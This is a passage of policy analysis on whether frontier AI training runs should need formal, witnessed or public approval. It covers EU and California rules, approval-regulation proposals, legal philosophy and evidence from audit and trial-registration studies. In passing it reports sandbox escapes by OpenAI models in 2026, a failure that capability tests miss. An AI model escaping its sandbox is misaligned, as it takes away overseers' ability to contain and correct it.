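The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will. Companies often know this before training ends because they book computing power well in advance. Under the Commission's guidelines, they should also estimate the total number of operations before a large pre-training run begins.

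Tarn would have known by 27 February that the run would pass 10²⁵ operations. If it planned to sell Heron's model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission's AI Office by 13 March, 11 days after the chips started. It would not have to wait for permission to start or continue the run.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show they meet the Act's safety duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time they put a model on the market, a Safety and Security Model Report.

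The Code comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring a training approval. Signatories commit to continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The Model Report must justify that judgement, describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders contributed. An official who read the report carefully could learn much of what was missing from the public accounts of OpenAI's restarts. But the company makes the judgement itself, the report can arrive months after training began, and its explanation of the decision need not list votes or dissents.

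The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies for breaching them was due to start a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in sales, the maximum is €300 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's $1 million per violation.

The table covers the main duties in California and the EU. None of these rules names an executive who must sign.

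| Document | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Being a large developer | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Company website | Yes |
| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By release | Company website | Yes |
| California: internal-use summary | An assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |
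| California: incident report | Discovery of a critical incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
| EU: notice | Model meets, or will meet, 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks | European Commission | No, but the Commission must publish a list of such models |
| EU Code: safety framework | Notice to the Commission | Ready within four weeks of the notice | AI Office | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
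| EU Code: Model Report | Placing a model on the market | By that date | AI Office | A summary, on the same condition |

### Who checks what companies file?

California lets companies design their own precautions and then has the government verify what they claim. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defend this as a way of gathering evidence when AI changes too fast for detailed rules. They say California must still strengthen the supply of people and methods for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first matters most for sign-offs, because an official who receives a company's summary of its own tests needs someone who can judge whether the tests were any good.

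Before SB 53 took effect, ARI, which favors stricter rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right about the contents of the filings, although a missing report or a late framework would be easy enough to spot.

In September 2026 California passed two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a developer to hire one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must be on a state register from January 2029. The audit report must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, state the audit's limits and include a signed and dated compliance statement.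 The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. Developers have some incentive to choose an audit, because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) then ordered advice on whether independent organisations should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They include state safety standards and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that incident reports would be due within 48 hours, and that companies would have to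 disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

Independent testing during training would go well beyond current law because it would give someone outside the company evidence before the release decision. It would amount to a training approval only if the company had to wait for the result. These are proposals, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

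Bills in Congress include the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, but neither had become law by early December 2026, so neither requires companies to accept an audit, obtain a certificate or publish an approval. A federal law could reduce the information states receive. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California may also accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least equivalent, even if the reports never reach the state.

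### What if a regulator had to say yes first?

Under approval regulation, a company may not go ahead until a regulator agrees, and the regulator decides based on tests the company must run. The US government approves new drugs and types of aircraft this way. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed version for frontier AI, based mainly on aircraft certification, with one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment.

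The process begins when a company reports how much computation it plans to use. If the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the company applies to a regulator for a Training Authorization. For most such projects, a board of officials and independent experts would examine the application, which has five parts:

- **Model details:** the design, the training data and where the company plans to deploy the model.
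- **Timeline:** the number of operations and the schedule for each stage of training.
- **Capability forecasts:** how well the model should perform at set points during training, with a margin of error.
- **Safety measures:** tests at frequent intervals, and protections strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than the company expects.
- **Security:** which data centres will hold the model, and what level of attacker they can resist.

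Training may start only once the regulator has verified the forecasts and the protections. During training, inspectors check that the run's scale, data and operations match the authorisation. The company tests saved copies of the model and compares the results with its forecasts. If the model does much better than predicted, the company must revise its forecasts and may have to strengthen its protections. The board can also halt the run, for example if the model matches the world's best models after a third of its training and is still improving quickly.

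Under this system, the authorisation would include Tarn's dataset and its 90-day schedule, so Heron would have breached it by restoring the pathogen research in the sixth week and by running for 130 days. Inspectors would have a good chance of catching either breach. The public might still see little, because applicants can mark details as proprietary so that the regulator can protect them.

The forecasts are meant to make up for having no model to test. They don't have to be exactly right, because the regulator keeps comparing them with results. The company also has a reason to be honest, since it would pay for unnecessary protections if it predicted too much capability and risk a pause if it predicted too little.

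But this works best for capabilities that improve fairly smoothly with computation. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026, such as the sandbox escapes, concerned models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. A model could stay within its forecasts on every capability test and still misbehave, so the safety tests during training would have to catch the misbehaviour.

*Certified Safe* also acknowledges that a company could use a model internally without authorisation, or lie about its computation to avoid the process altogether, although spending on that scale is hard to hide. The regulator would also need specific requirements for deployment, and nobody has a set for frontier models as clear as the one for aircraft. US aviation rules, for example, require emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Under the proposal, a first version might cover only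 deployment and add approval before training later.

### Why the drug-approval model fits poorly

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is sceptical of FDA-style approval for frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval works because of conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet.

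One is a clearly defined product. A drug company tests a particular molecule, and results from thousands of patients all concern that molecule. But developers can alter an AI model through further training or by connecting it to new tools, and either can change how dangerous it is. A regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new approval. Regulators approving training runs would similarly have to decide when a changed run counts as a new one. OpenAI's plan to put the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra through more reinforcement learning shows how hard that could be.

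Drug regulators also know much better what to look for. Liver damage is a familiar side effect that doctors can measure, and a large trial gives a reasonable estimate of how often it occurs. Many of the worst possible harms from AI have never happened, so nobody can estimate how often they occur, and nobody may have thought to test for some of them. Carpenter and Ezell regard this mismatch as perhaps the most important obstacle.

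The other main obstacle is enforcement. The FDA can usually find out that a company is running a drug trial, because hospitals, funders and outside scientists are involved and the drug must be registered first. AI companies can train and test in private. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to keep their commitments once a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of 85 required follow-up studies. Bank supervision, another model they consider, relies on more than 60,000 examiners across US government agencies.

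AI is in some ways easier to regulate because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the computing power they need is hard to hide from the firms that supply it. Carpenter and Ezell also see a reason to act earlier than a drug regulator would. Thieves can copy a model that its developer never released, while a failed drug on a shelf poses little danger. They therefore ask whether a large training run should itself need approval.

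The approximate equivalent of a training approval in drug regulation is the FDA's permission to start testing a new drug on people, which a company needs long before it can ask to sell the drug. At that stage the FDA has to decide whether the experiment is safe enough to run, which takes much less evidence than approving the product. A training regulator could similarly focus on containment, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. That would avoid some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections about measuring a finished model's risks, but the problem of enforcement would remain.

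Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. The US drug law of 1906 let the government remove most drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting, could likewise teach regulators what to test and how to enforce it. SB 53 and the EU's notices may now be providing some of that experience. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, with this gradual approach, the most severe harms could come first and be very hard to recover from.

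## Why make an approval a formal act that others witness?

Under current law, Tarn's chief executive could have approved Heron in a two-line email that nobody else read. A more formal procedure takes time and might not improve the decision. Whether it is worth having depends on what people expect it to achieve, and their expectations have been quite different.

### Evidence, caution and a clear line

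Contract law has dealt with a version of this problem for centuries, because courts have to decide which promises to enforce. They often require serious promises to take a particular form, such as a signed document or, in earlier times, a wax seal. In "Consideration and Form" (1941), the American legal scholar Lon Fuller asked what such formalities were for. Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, describes three functions in Fuller's account: formalities provide good evidence of what the parties agreed, make them think carefully before they commit themselves, and draw a clear line between promises that courts will enforce and those they won't.

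Providing evidence is the function of a formal act that applies most easily to a training approval. If Tarn's five committee members had each signed a dated page stating the 20% limit, nobody could later claim that the limit had been 40% or that all five had agreed. The two objectors would have had to sign or refuse, and a refusal would have left a signature missing from the record.

Signing might also make people more careful. A member who has to sign beneath the words "I have read the results of the tests with refusals switched off" may realise that they haven't seen any such results. Researchers in other fields have studied how often signatures change behaviour.

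The clear line is probably the most valuable benefit, because it is hard to pin down when training starts. If no run above a certain size may begin without a signed form, engineers know when they need permission. But breaking the rule needs to have a consequence. Kennedy explains that a promise without the required form was void, however obvious the parties' intentions. The equivalent at Tarn would be to give an unsigned run no chips, even if everyone knows the chief executive wants it to go ahead.

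Fuller recognised that circumstances can sometimes serve the same purposes as a formality. An expensive training run leaves invoices and computer logs, and nobody starts one on impulse. However, those records show that the run took place, not that anyone considered its safety, and the expense mostly makes people careful about money.

Formalities can also lose their meaning over time. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a law school text, reprints the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg's account of how this happened to the seal. Sealing a document once involved hot wax and an object that represented its owner. Later, the printed initials "L.S." were enough in most American states, and few people who signed next to them knew what they meant. A training approval could lose its meaning much faster if a manager had to click "approve" forty times a week, which is a reason to reserve the formal procedure for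 a few large decisions.

### An approval is something people do

The British philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out, in lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. When the right person at a launch says "I name this ship", the ship gets its name. Austin called such sentences performatives, and "I approve this run" is one of them. Heron has no approval until the chief executive says it.

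Performatives can go wrong in ways that descriptions can't. If a junior engineer tries to approve Heron, the act misfires, and Heron still has no approval. If the chief executive approves it while privately thinking it too dangerous, Austin would call this an abuse, but the approval counts. An outsider can detect a misfire by comparing the record with the company's rules, but detecting an abuse takes evidence of what the chief executive believed.

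This helps explain why OpenAI's accounts of its restarts in 2026 were hard to assess. They described the safeguards but not the act by which someone with authority allowed training to resume, so outsiders could not check whether the approval was valid.

A safety sign-off is only partly a performative, though. Austin distinguished verdicts, which are findings based on evidence, from decisions that something shall be done. "Safe enough to proceed" contains both. The right person following the right procedure can authorise a run, but that doesn't make the run any safer if the finding is wrong.

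### Publicity as discipline

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, wanted the public to watch officials because he expected them to neglect their duties otherwise. In an essay on legislative procedure, written around the start of the French Revolution, he proposed that a legislature publish every motion, the arguments for and against it, the result, the number of votes, the voters' names and the reports behind the decision.

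Bentham's list would have shown the three-to-two vote on Heron and the missing objections. It would not have included the 31% test score, because the committee never received it, but an expert reader might have noticed that the only score came from the version customers use. It also would not have shown the 40 extra days of training, which came after the decision.

Publicity can also give people grounds for trust. *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017) argues that trust and distrust go together in Bentham's account. This makes sense if officials behave better because suspicious people are watching, since everyone else then has a reason to trust those officials.

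Most people cannot judge a safety case, but publicity informs those who can, and others learn from them. Bentham made a similar argument when he divided the public into those who pay no attention, those who borrow other people's opinions and those who judge for themselves. For frontier AI, the people who judge for themselves would be a fairly small group of researchers, and they would need the technical evidence that companies least want to publish. Bentham also accepted that publicity should stop where it would help an enemy, and a company training a model with dangerous hacking skills could invoke that exception often.

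The same reasoning applies to governments that examine models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that in June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration still had not published the rules by August. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that public oversight is essential if the government is to review these models, and that Congress needs full access to the framework while it writes its own rules. There may be good reasons to keep a test's contents secret, but they don't obviously apply to the procedure.

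### What a room full of people knows

People who receive the same news privately don't know who else has heard it. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies solve this problem by creating common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters when people will act only if enough others do. Chwe used this idea to explain why companies use Super Bowl ads to sell products that people want only if others buy them too.

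Suppose two AI companies would each pause a large training run if the other did. Compared with continuing to train, a joint pause is worth 2 to each company, in arbitrary units, and pausing alone is worth −4. Each will therefore pause only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause. A regulator writes to both in confidence to propose a pause. Both get the letter and like the idea, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other got one, so both carry on training.

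If the regulator had made the same proposal with both chief executives in the room, neither could have had that doubt. They would still have had to trust each other to keep to the pause. The confidential reports that California collects can inform an official, but they cannot give rival companies this kind of shared knowledge.

Common knowledge can help inside a company too. If Tarn had read out the terms of Heron's approval to the whole training team, the engineer who restored the pathogen research in the sixth week would have known that every colleague could recognise the breach. Anyone on the team who wanted to object would also have known that the others would understand why.

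### When people believe a public promise

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that opponents have more reason to believe a leader's public threat than a private one, because a leader who backs down from a public threat loses standing at home. Political scientists call that loss an audience cost. Fearon later called this kind of commitment "tying hands" and contrasted it with "sinking costs", in which a leader spends something now that a less determined leader would not.

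The evidence on audience costs is mixed. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that people disapproved more of a leader who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises and argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make such clear threats, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency.

The more basic difficulty with a promise about training is that the audience has to find out when a company breaks it. If Tarn promised on television to stop Heron after 90 days, it could still run Heron for 130 without incurring any audience cost, because nobody outside would know. Audiences can more easily enforce promises about documents. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, for example, critics could compare the old policy with the new one.

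A pause is a more convincing signal than a promise because a company that pauses may lose its lead, and a company that cared little about safety would be reluctant to risk that. But a pause that outsiders cannot confirm, such as the one OpenAI reported in August, is much weaker evidence than that risk would suggest.

Miles Brundage's essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 US election, applies the idea of credible signals to AI companies and governments. He wants them to be able to demonstrate that they are not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be highly confident that a developer's statements about testing and use are complete and accurate. If the developer began planning to cause harm, they should see signs of it early enough to respond. Brundage thought that no pre-release testing had come close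 to this standard.

Brundage mainly argues that a company will be tempted to cut corners if it suspects its rivals of doing so, but can take care without fear of falling behind if it knows they are careful too. The evidence that would reassure rivals may reveal trade secrets or weaken security, so he suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without sharing everything behind them. He would also pay whistleblowers who reported, for instance, that a company had deceptively chosen which model to show its auditors. Such a payment might have led someone to report the second test at Tarn.

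### The right to decide

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, argues that anyone who takes a high-risk decision should seek authority for it that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow, because people can be biased or mistaken without realising it, and others will bear the consequences. Better evidence would not fully address this concern.

Saunders traces this view to the drafting of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. The initial draft did not rule out releasing a model at the Critical level, and a senior executive asked, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues pressed OpenAI to commit to not releasing one, and it did. He remained uncomfortable because the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. At Tarn, he would presumably object that a handful of employees had decided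 for everybody else, even if an inspector had watched them.

One reply to Saunders is that informing people matters more than getting authority from them. If the public knows what the models can do, how a company decides whether they are safe, and what it concluded, other institutions have a chance to prevent the worst mistakes. Another reply is that the public is too large an audience. People misunderstand a company's statements, so the company says less, people misunderstand it more, and eventually only the press office speaks. On this view, a company does better to answer to a small group that examines it closely, in a way that outsiders can inspect.

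Both replies have some merit, but information helps only if someone can still act on it, and OpenAI announced its restarts too late for that. A workable compromise is to ask how many people without a stake in the outcome have studied the safety case, and how far they agree. Ten advisers chosen by the company or the government would be better than none, though they would not satisfy Saunders's principle.

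### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments, at a White House meeting on 29 September 2026. Trump posted the text online that evening. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

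The accord has four layers of control and audit:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

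None of these is a training approval. The company has to monitor a run once it starts, but nobody has to approve the run beforehand.

The accord also has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it includes no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not define what makes an auditor independent. The companies don't have to publish the audits either.

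The signing worked well as evidence. Anyone can read the text and see who signed it and when, so no signatory can plausibly deny signing it. But it shows only a general commitment, not a decision about any particular model.

The signing probably did less to make the executives think, because several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to having independent evaluators (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

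The accord also left unclear whether its signatories were making a recommendation or a promise. Eastland reports that the document suggested companies "should" adopt the four layers, but the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also includes "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Amodei told reporters the same day that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

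The public signing's main achievement was common knowledge. Each company knows what the others signed and knows that they know it too. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But the companies can police only what they can see, and the accord gives them no right to read each other's audits.

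At first the accord created little risk of audience costs, because it had no deadlines to miss. That changed on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without an answer would be embarrassed, which was unlikely under the September text alone.

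An elected president's signature gave the accord some of the authority Saunders wants, but it left the decisions with the companies. Earlier that day, Trump had promised the government would not limit AI development. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between companies could reduce the risks.

### What a public audience can spoil

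A public signing also puts pressure on the people who sign. Earlier in September Trump had rebuked Amodei on social media for pledging to slow cutting-edge AI development. After the lunch on 29 September he called Amodei over to speak to reporters, leaned in and told him to "be careful", according to Eastland. Amodei said that the technology had very real risks and everyone needed to work together to "win safely". He may have meant exactly that, but it is hard to express reservations while standing beside the president. A safety officer who had to sign an approval at a product launch would face similar pressure from an employer.

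Public audiences also reward confidence. On the day OpenAI published its training guidelines, Sam Altman said in a television interview that the company sometimes paced its progress by not training a model, and that it needed to be able to make "very confident safety cases". The guidelines described such cases as an aspiration. The two statements are compatible, but viewers of the interview would have got a rosier picture than readers of the guidelines.

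Publicity can also make it harder to change one's mind. James Madison later said that the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution could not have succeeded if its debates had been public, because secrecy left delegates free to abandon opinions that no longer persuaded them. A committee member who had publicly declared Heron safe in February might hesitate to stop it in April. Tarn could reduce this problem by writing the conditions for stopping into the approval, so a member who voted to stop would be applying the decision rather than reversing it.

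The convention also shows that people can deliberate in private and still act in public. The delegates published a signed text, and three who had stayed to the end refused to sign it. The public could therefore identify these dissenters without having heard the debates.

### One credible witness or the public?

One credible witness is enough to provide evidence of an approval, and may encourage more caution than a large audience. An outside lawyer with a dated copy can prove what Tarn approved. A chief executive may also think harder when answering questions from one well-informed person than when reading a statement to a crowd. The engineers who start the chips must know whether an approval exists for it to mark a clear line, but they don't need an outside audience. Brundage's auditor can reassure a rival privately if the rival trusts the auditor.

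Common knowledge requires everyone who has to coordinate to be present or to receive the same open announcement. For a joint pause, that might mean half a dozen companies. Audience costs depend on people who can impose them, such as voters, customers or investors. The case for a public audience is strongest for Bentham's discipline and Saunders's broad authority, because a company can choose a sympathetic witness much more easily than a sympathetic public. Even then, the public could learn the names, votes and terms while a witness examined the confidential evidence.

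The witness must also be free to speak. Saunders points out that OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign agreements that put millions of dollars of their equity at risk if they criticised the company. The company could have dismissed a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and used such an agreement to keep that person quiet. OpenAI took steps to withdraw the agreements only after they became public.

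## What happened in other fields when approvals were signed, published or witnessed?

Nobody has yet measured whether a formal sign-off makes an AI company more careful. In several other fields, though, people had to start signing, declaring or publishing their decisions on a known date. Researchers have compared what people did before and after that date, with mixed results.

### Chief executives under oath

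In June 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to make sworn statements about their accounts. They could either swear to a fixed text declaring the accounts accurate or describe under oath the facts that would make that text wrong. They also had to state whether they had reviewed the statement with the board's audit committee. The SEC published their responses, and estimated that each statement would take about 25 hours of work.

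Making signers choose between two sworn statements was clever because they couldn't submit a vaguer one. If AI companies had faced a similar choice, and one statement had been that no member of the safety committee objected, Tarn's chief executive would have had to describe the two objections to Heron or lie under oath.

If investors had learned anything new from the oaths, share prices should have moved. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem checked the share prices of 688 companies that had to certify by 14 August. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* they called certification a "non-event", both for the companies that certified and for those that didn't. Only a handful failed to certify, and investors already knew that most of those were in trouble. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said in *FSU researcher* (Yeager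 2007).

Other researchers disagreed. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reported that shares in certifying companies rose on average by more than the market would explain. Griffin (2003) sent the SEC a study, written with David Lont, that criticised the design of Bhattacharya's test. One objection was that its measure of normal price movements included days when a reaction was likely, which would make any reaction harder to detect. Griffin and Lont measured how far prices moved in either direction and found unusually large movements around the order and the first filings. These movements do not necessarily mean that investors were reassured. Griffin thought investors were uncertain, and possibly confused, about what the new rules would cost.

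Griffin and Lont also counted 631 of the 695 companies due on 14 August as filing on time, but only 334 filings fully met the requirement by the end of the next day. The rest needed further analysis or information. The SEC could tell which filings met the requirement because it had prescribed the wording, whereas AI companies mostly choose their own words when they announce that a model is safe enough.

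The most relevant result for AI comes from *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003), which studied the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order. All of them certified on time, and on the day they did so their shares rose by 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected, mainly because of the banks that certified early. The effect was larger for banks that were harder for outsiders to assess, such as those with more risky lending. AI companies are also hard to assess from outside, so an oath from an AI company's chief executive might be more informative than one from the head of a supermarket chain. However, a false oath was riskier for the banks because they already sent quarterly accounts to the Federal Reserve, whose staff reviewed them and spot-checked the underlying figures. Nobody yet routinely checks AI companies' safety cases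 in this way.

### Auditors who sign their names

Share prices show what investors learned, but not whether anyone worked more carefully. Research on auditors comes closer to testing that. An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts. For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, the UK required these partners to sign the audit report in their own names.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared UK companies' accounts before the signature rule and in its first year. Abnormal accruals fell. These are accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain, and they can be a sign that managers manipulated profits. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, auditors expressed reservations more often, and audits became more expensive. Comparisons with companies in the US and elsewhere in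 Europe generally supported the conclusion that audits had improved.

The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered a similar rule in 2009 and stressed the psychological effect of signing. Audit firms objected that partners would face more lawsuits, and the board eventually adopted a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The partner still signs only the firm's name on the report.

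*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues, 2019) compared the first audits under the American rule with the previous year's audits of the same companies, using samples of 2,203 to 3,226 companies. Two of the three main measures of audit quality improved and one got worse. Chan Li had also worked on the UK study.

Those changes might have happened without the rule, so the researchers subtracted the changes at companies it should not have affected, a method called difference-in-differences. One comparison group had already named its audit partners at shareholder meetings. In the other, auditors signed the reports shortly before the rule began. After this correction, eight of nine quality measures showed no statistically significant effect. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first group but not the second.

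The American null result is fairly informative, even though a study can miss an effect by being too small. Carcello and Li's comparable estimate for the UK was a fall of 0.041 in abnormal accruals. The 95% confidence interval for the American estimate ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. If the American rule did reduce abnormal accruals, the reduction was probably less than half as large as the one in the UK.

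The evidence is too mixed to conclude that signing works and being named on a form doesn't. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* detected no substantial change in quality when Dutch partners began to sign. *The facade of accountability* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Carcello and Li about the same UK rule. It compared UK companies with those in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier, and found that manipulation of profits increased after UK partners began to sign. The UK rule took effect during a financial crisis that hit countries differently, so the choice of comparison could easily change the result. An AI company's board therefore shouldn't assume that a signature will improve the work being approved.

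Putting a name to a decision may also make people defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that after the American rule on naming audit partners, auditors more often warned that a company might not survive, and more of their warnings were false alarms. A named executive might likewise refuse training runs that would have been harmless. Some false alarms may be worth accepting given how bad the worst outcomes could be, though the company would lose a harmless training run each time.

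Some objectors told the PCAOB that named partners might receive threats of violence. The board answered that companies had long had to name their directors and financial executives, with no indication that this had put them in greater danger. That answer is reasonable for a chief executive who approves a training run, but less convincing for an engineer who objected to one.

### Signing at the top of the form

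For several years, having people sign a form before they filled it in seemed to be an easy, inexpensive way to make their answers more honest. Lisa Shu and four colleagues argued for this in a 2012 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a laboratory experiment, participants were paid for each puzzle they reported solving. Of those who signed at the top of the form, 37% exaggerated, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a second experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Government agencies adopted the idea.

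In 2020 the original researchers and two others reported that signing first made no difference in five new experiments on the same idea, with 4,559 participants, or in a close repeat of the laboratory experiment, with 1,235. The following year, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Customers' reported mileages were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, which would not happen with real drivers. The journal retracted the original study in September 2021.

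The failed experiments tested where people sign, so they don't prove that signing is useless. They suggest that Tarn would gain nothing by moving the signature line. It would do better to make the statement specific enough that an investigator could later prove it false.

### Declaring the test before the result

Medical researchers used to be fairly free to decide which results counted after seeing them. A heart trial might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If the drug did nothing for deaths but seemed to reduce strokes, the researchers could present the trial as one about strokes. Registration makes this harder because researchers must declare a primary outcome in a public database in advance.

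*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 published later had been registered, and only two (8%) reported such a benefit.

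Other changes could have contributed to the fall. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, but researchers had used placebos about equally often in both periods. Drug company funding should have pushed the results in the other direction. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall.

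Probably the most informative figure is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. Without registration, those 12 trials might have been able to announce a success.

Tarn's testers had the same kind of choice, and the committee saw only the lower of their two scores. If Tarn had registered its test in advance and specified that refusals would be switched off, anyone who read the approval could have asked for the missing score.

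Someone still has to compare a trial's published results with its declared plan. Ben Goldacre, a doctor at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They found that 58 had discrepancies they thought required a letter of correction, and the journals published only 23 of those letters. Many researchers did not register their trials at all. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Leading journals had required registration for a decade by then.

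### When the Federal Reserve's debates became public

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Until 1993, most of its members believed that staff recorded meetings only to help write the minutes and then erased the tapes. That October, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts, and it soon agreed to publish them after five years. Members then knew that both their past remarks and anything they said in later meetings would become public.

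In a 2018 paper, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used this change to test two predictions. Publicity might make members prepare more thoroughly, which they called discipline, and it might make them afraid to stand out, which they called conformity. They used software to sort the speech in transcripts of 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 by topic. Publicity should have affected newer members more than veterans, since newer members had more of a reputation to build. Comparing how the two groups changed let them set aside trends that affected the whole committee.

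They found both effects, in different parts of the meeting. When the committee discussed the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more data than before. In the interest rate debate that followed, they participated less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had earlier found that members also became less willing to voice disagreement with his proposals.

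Hansen and his colleagues then measured a member's influence by the extent to which later speakers took up the topics that member had raised. Newer members' influence grew, which suggested that the benefits of preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. The measure is sensible, but it doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

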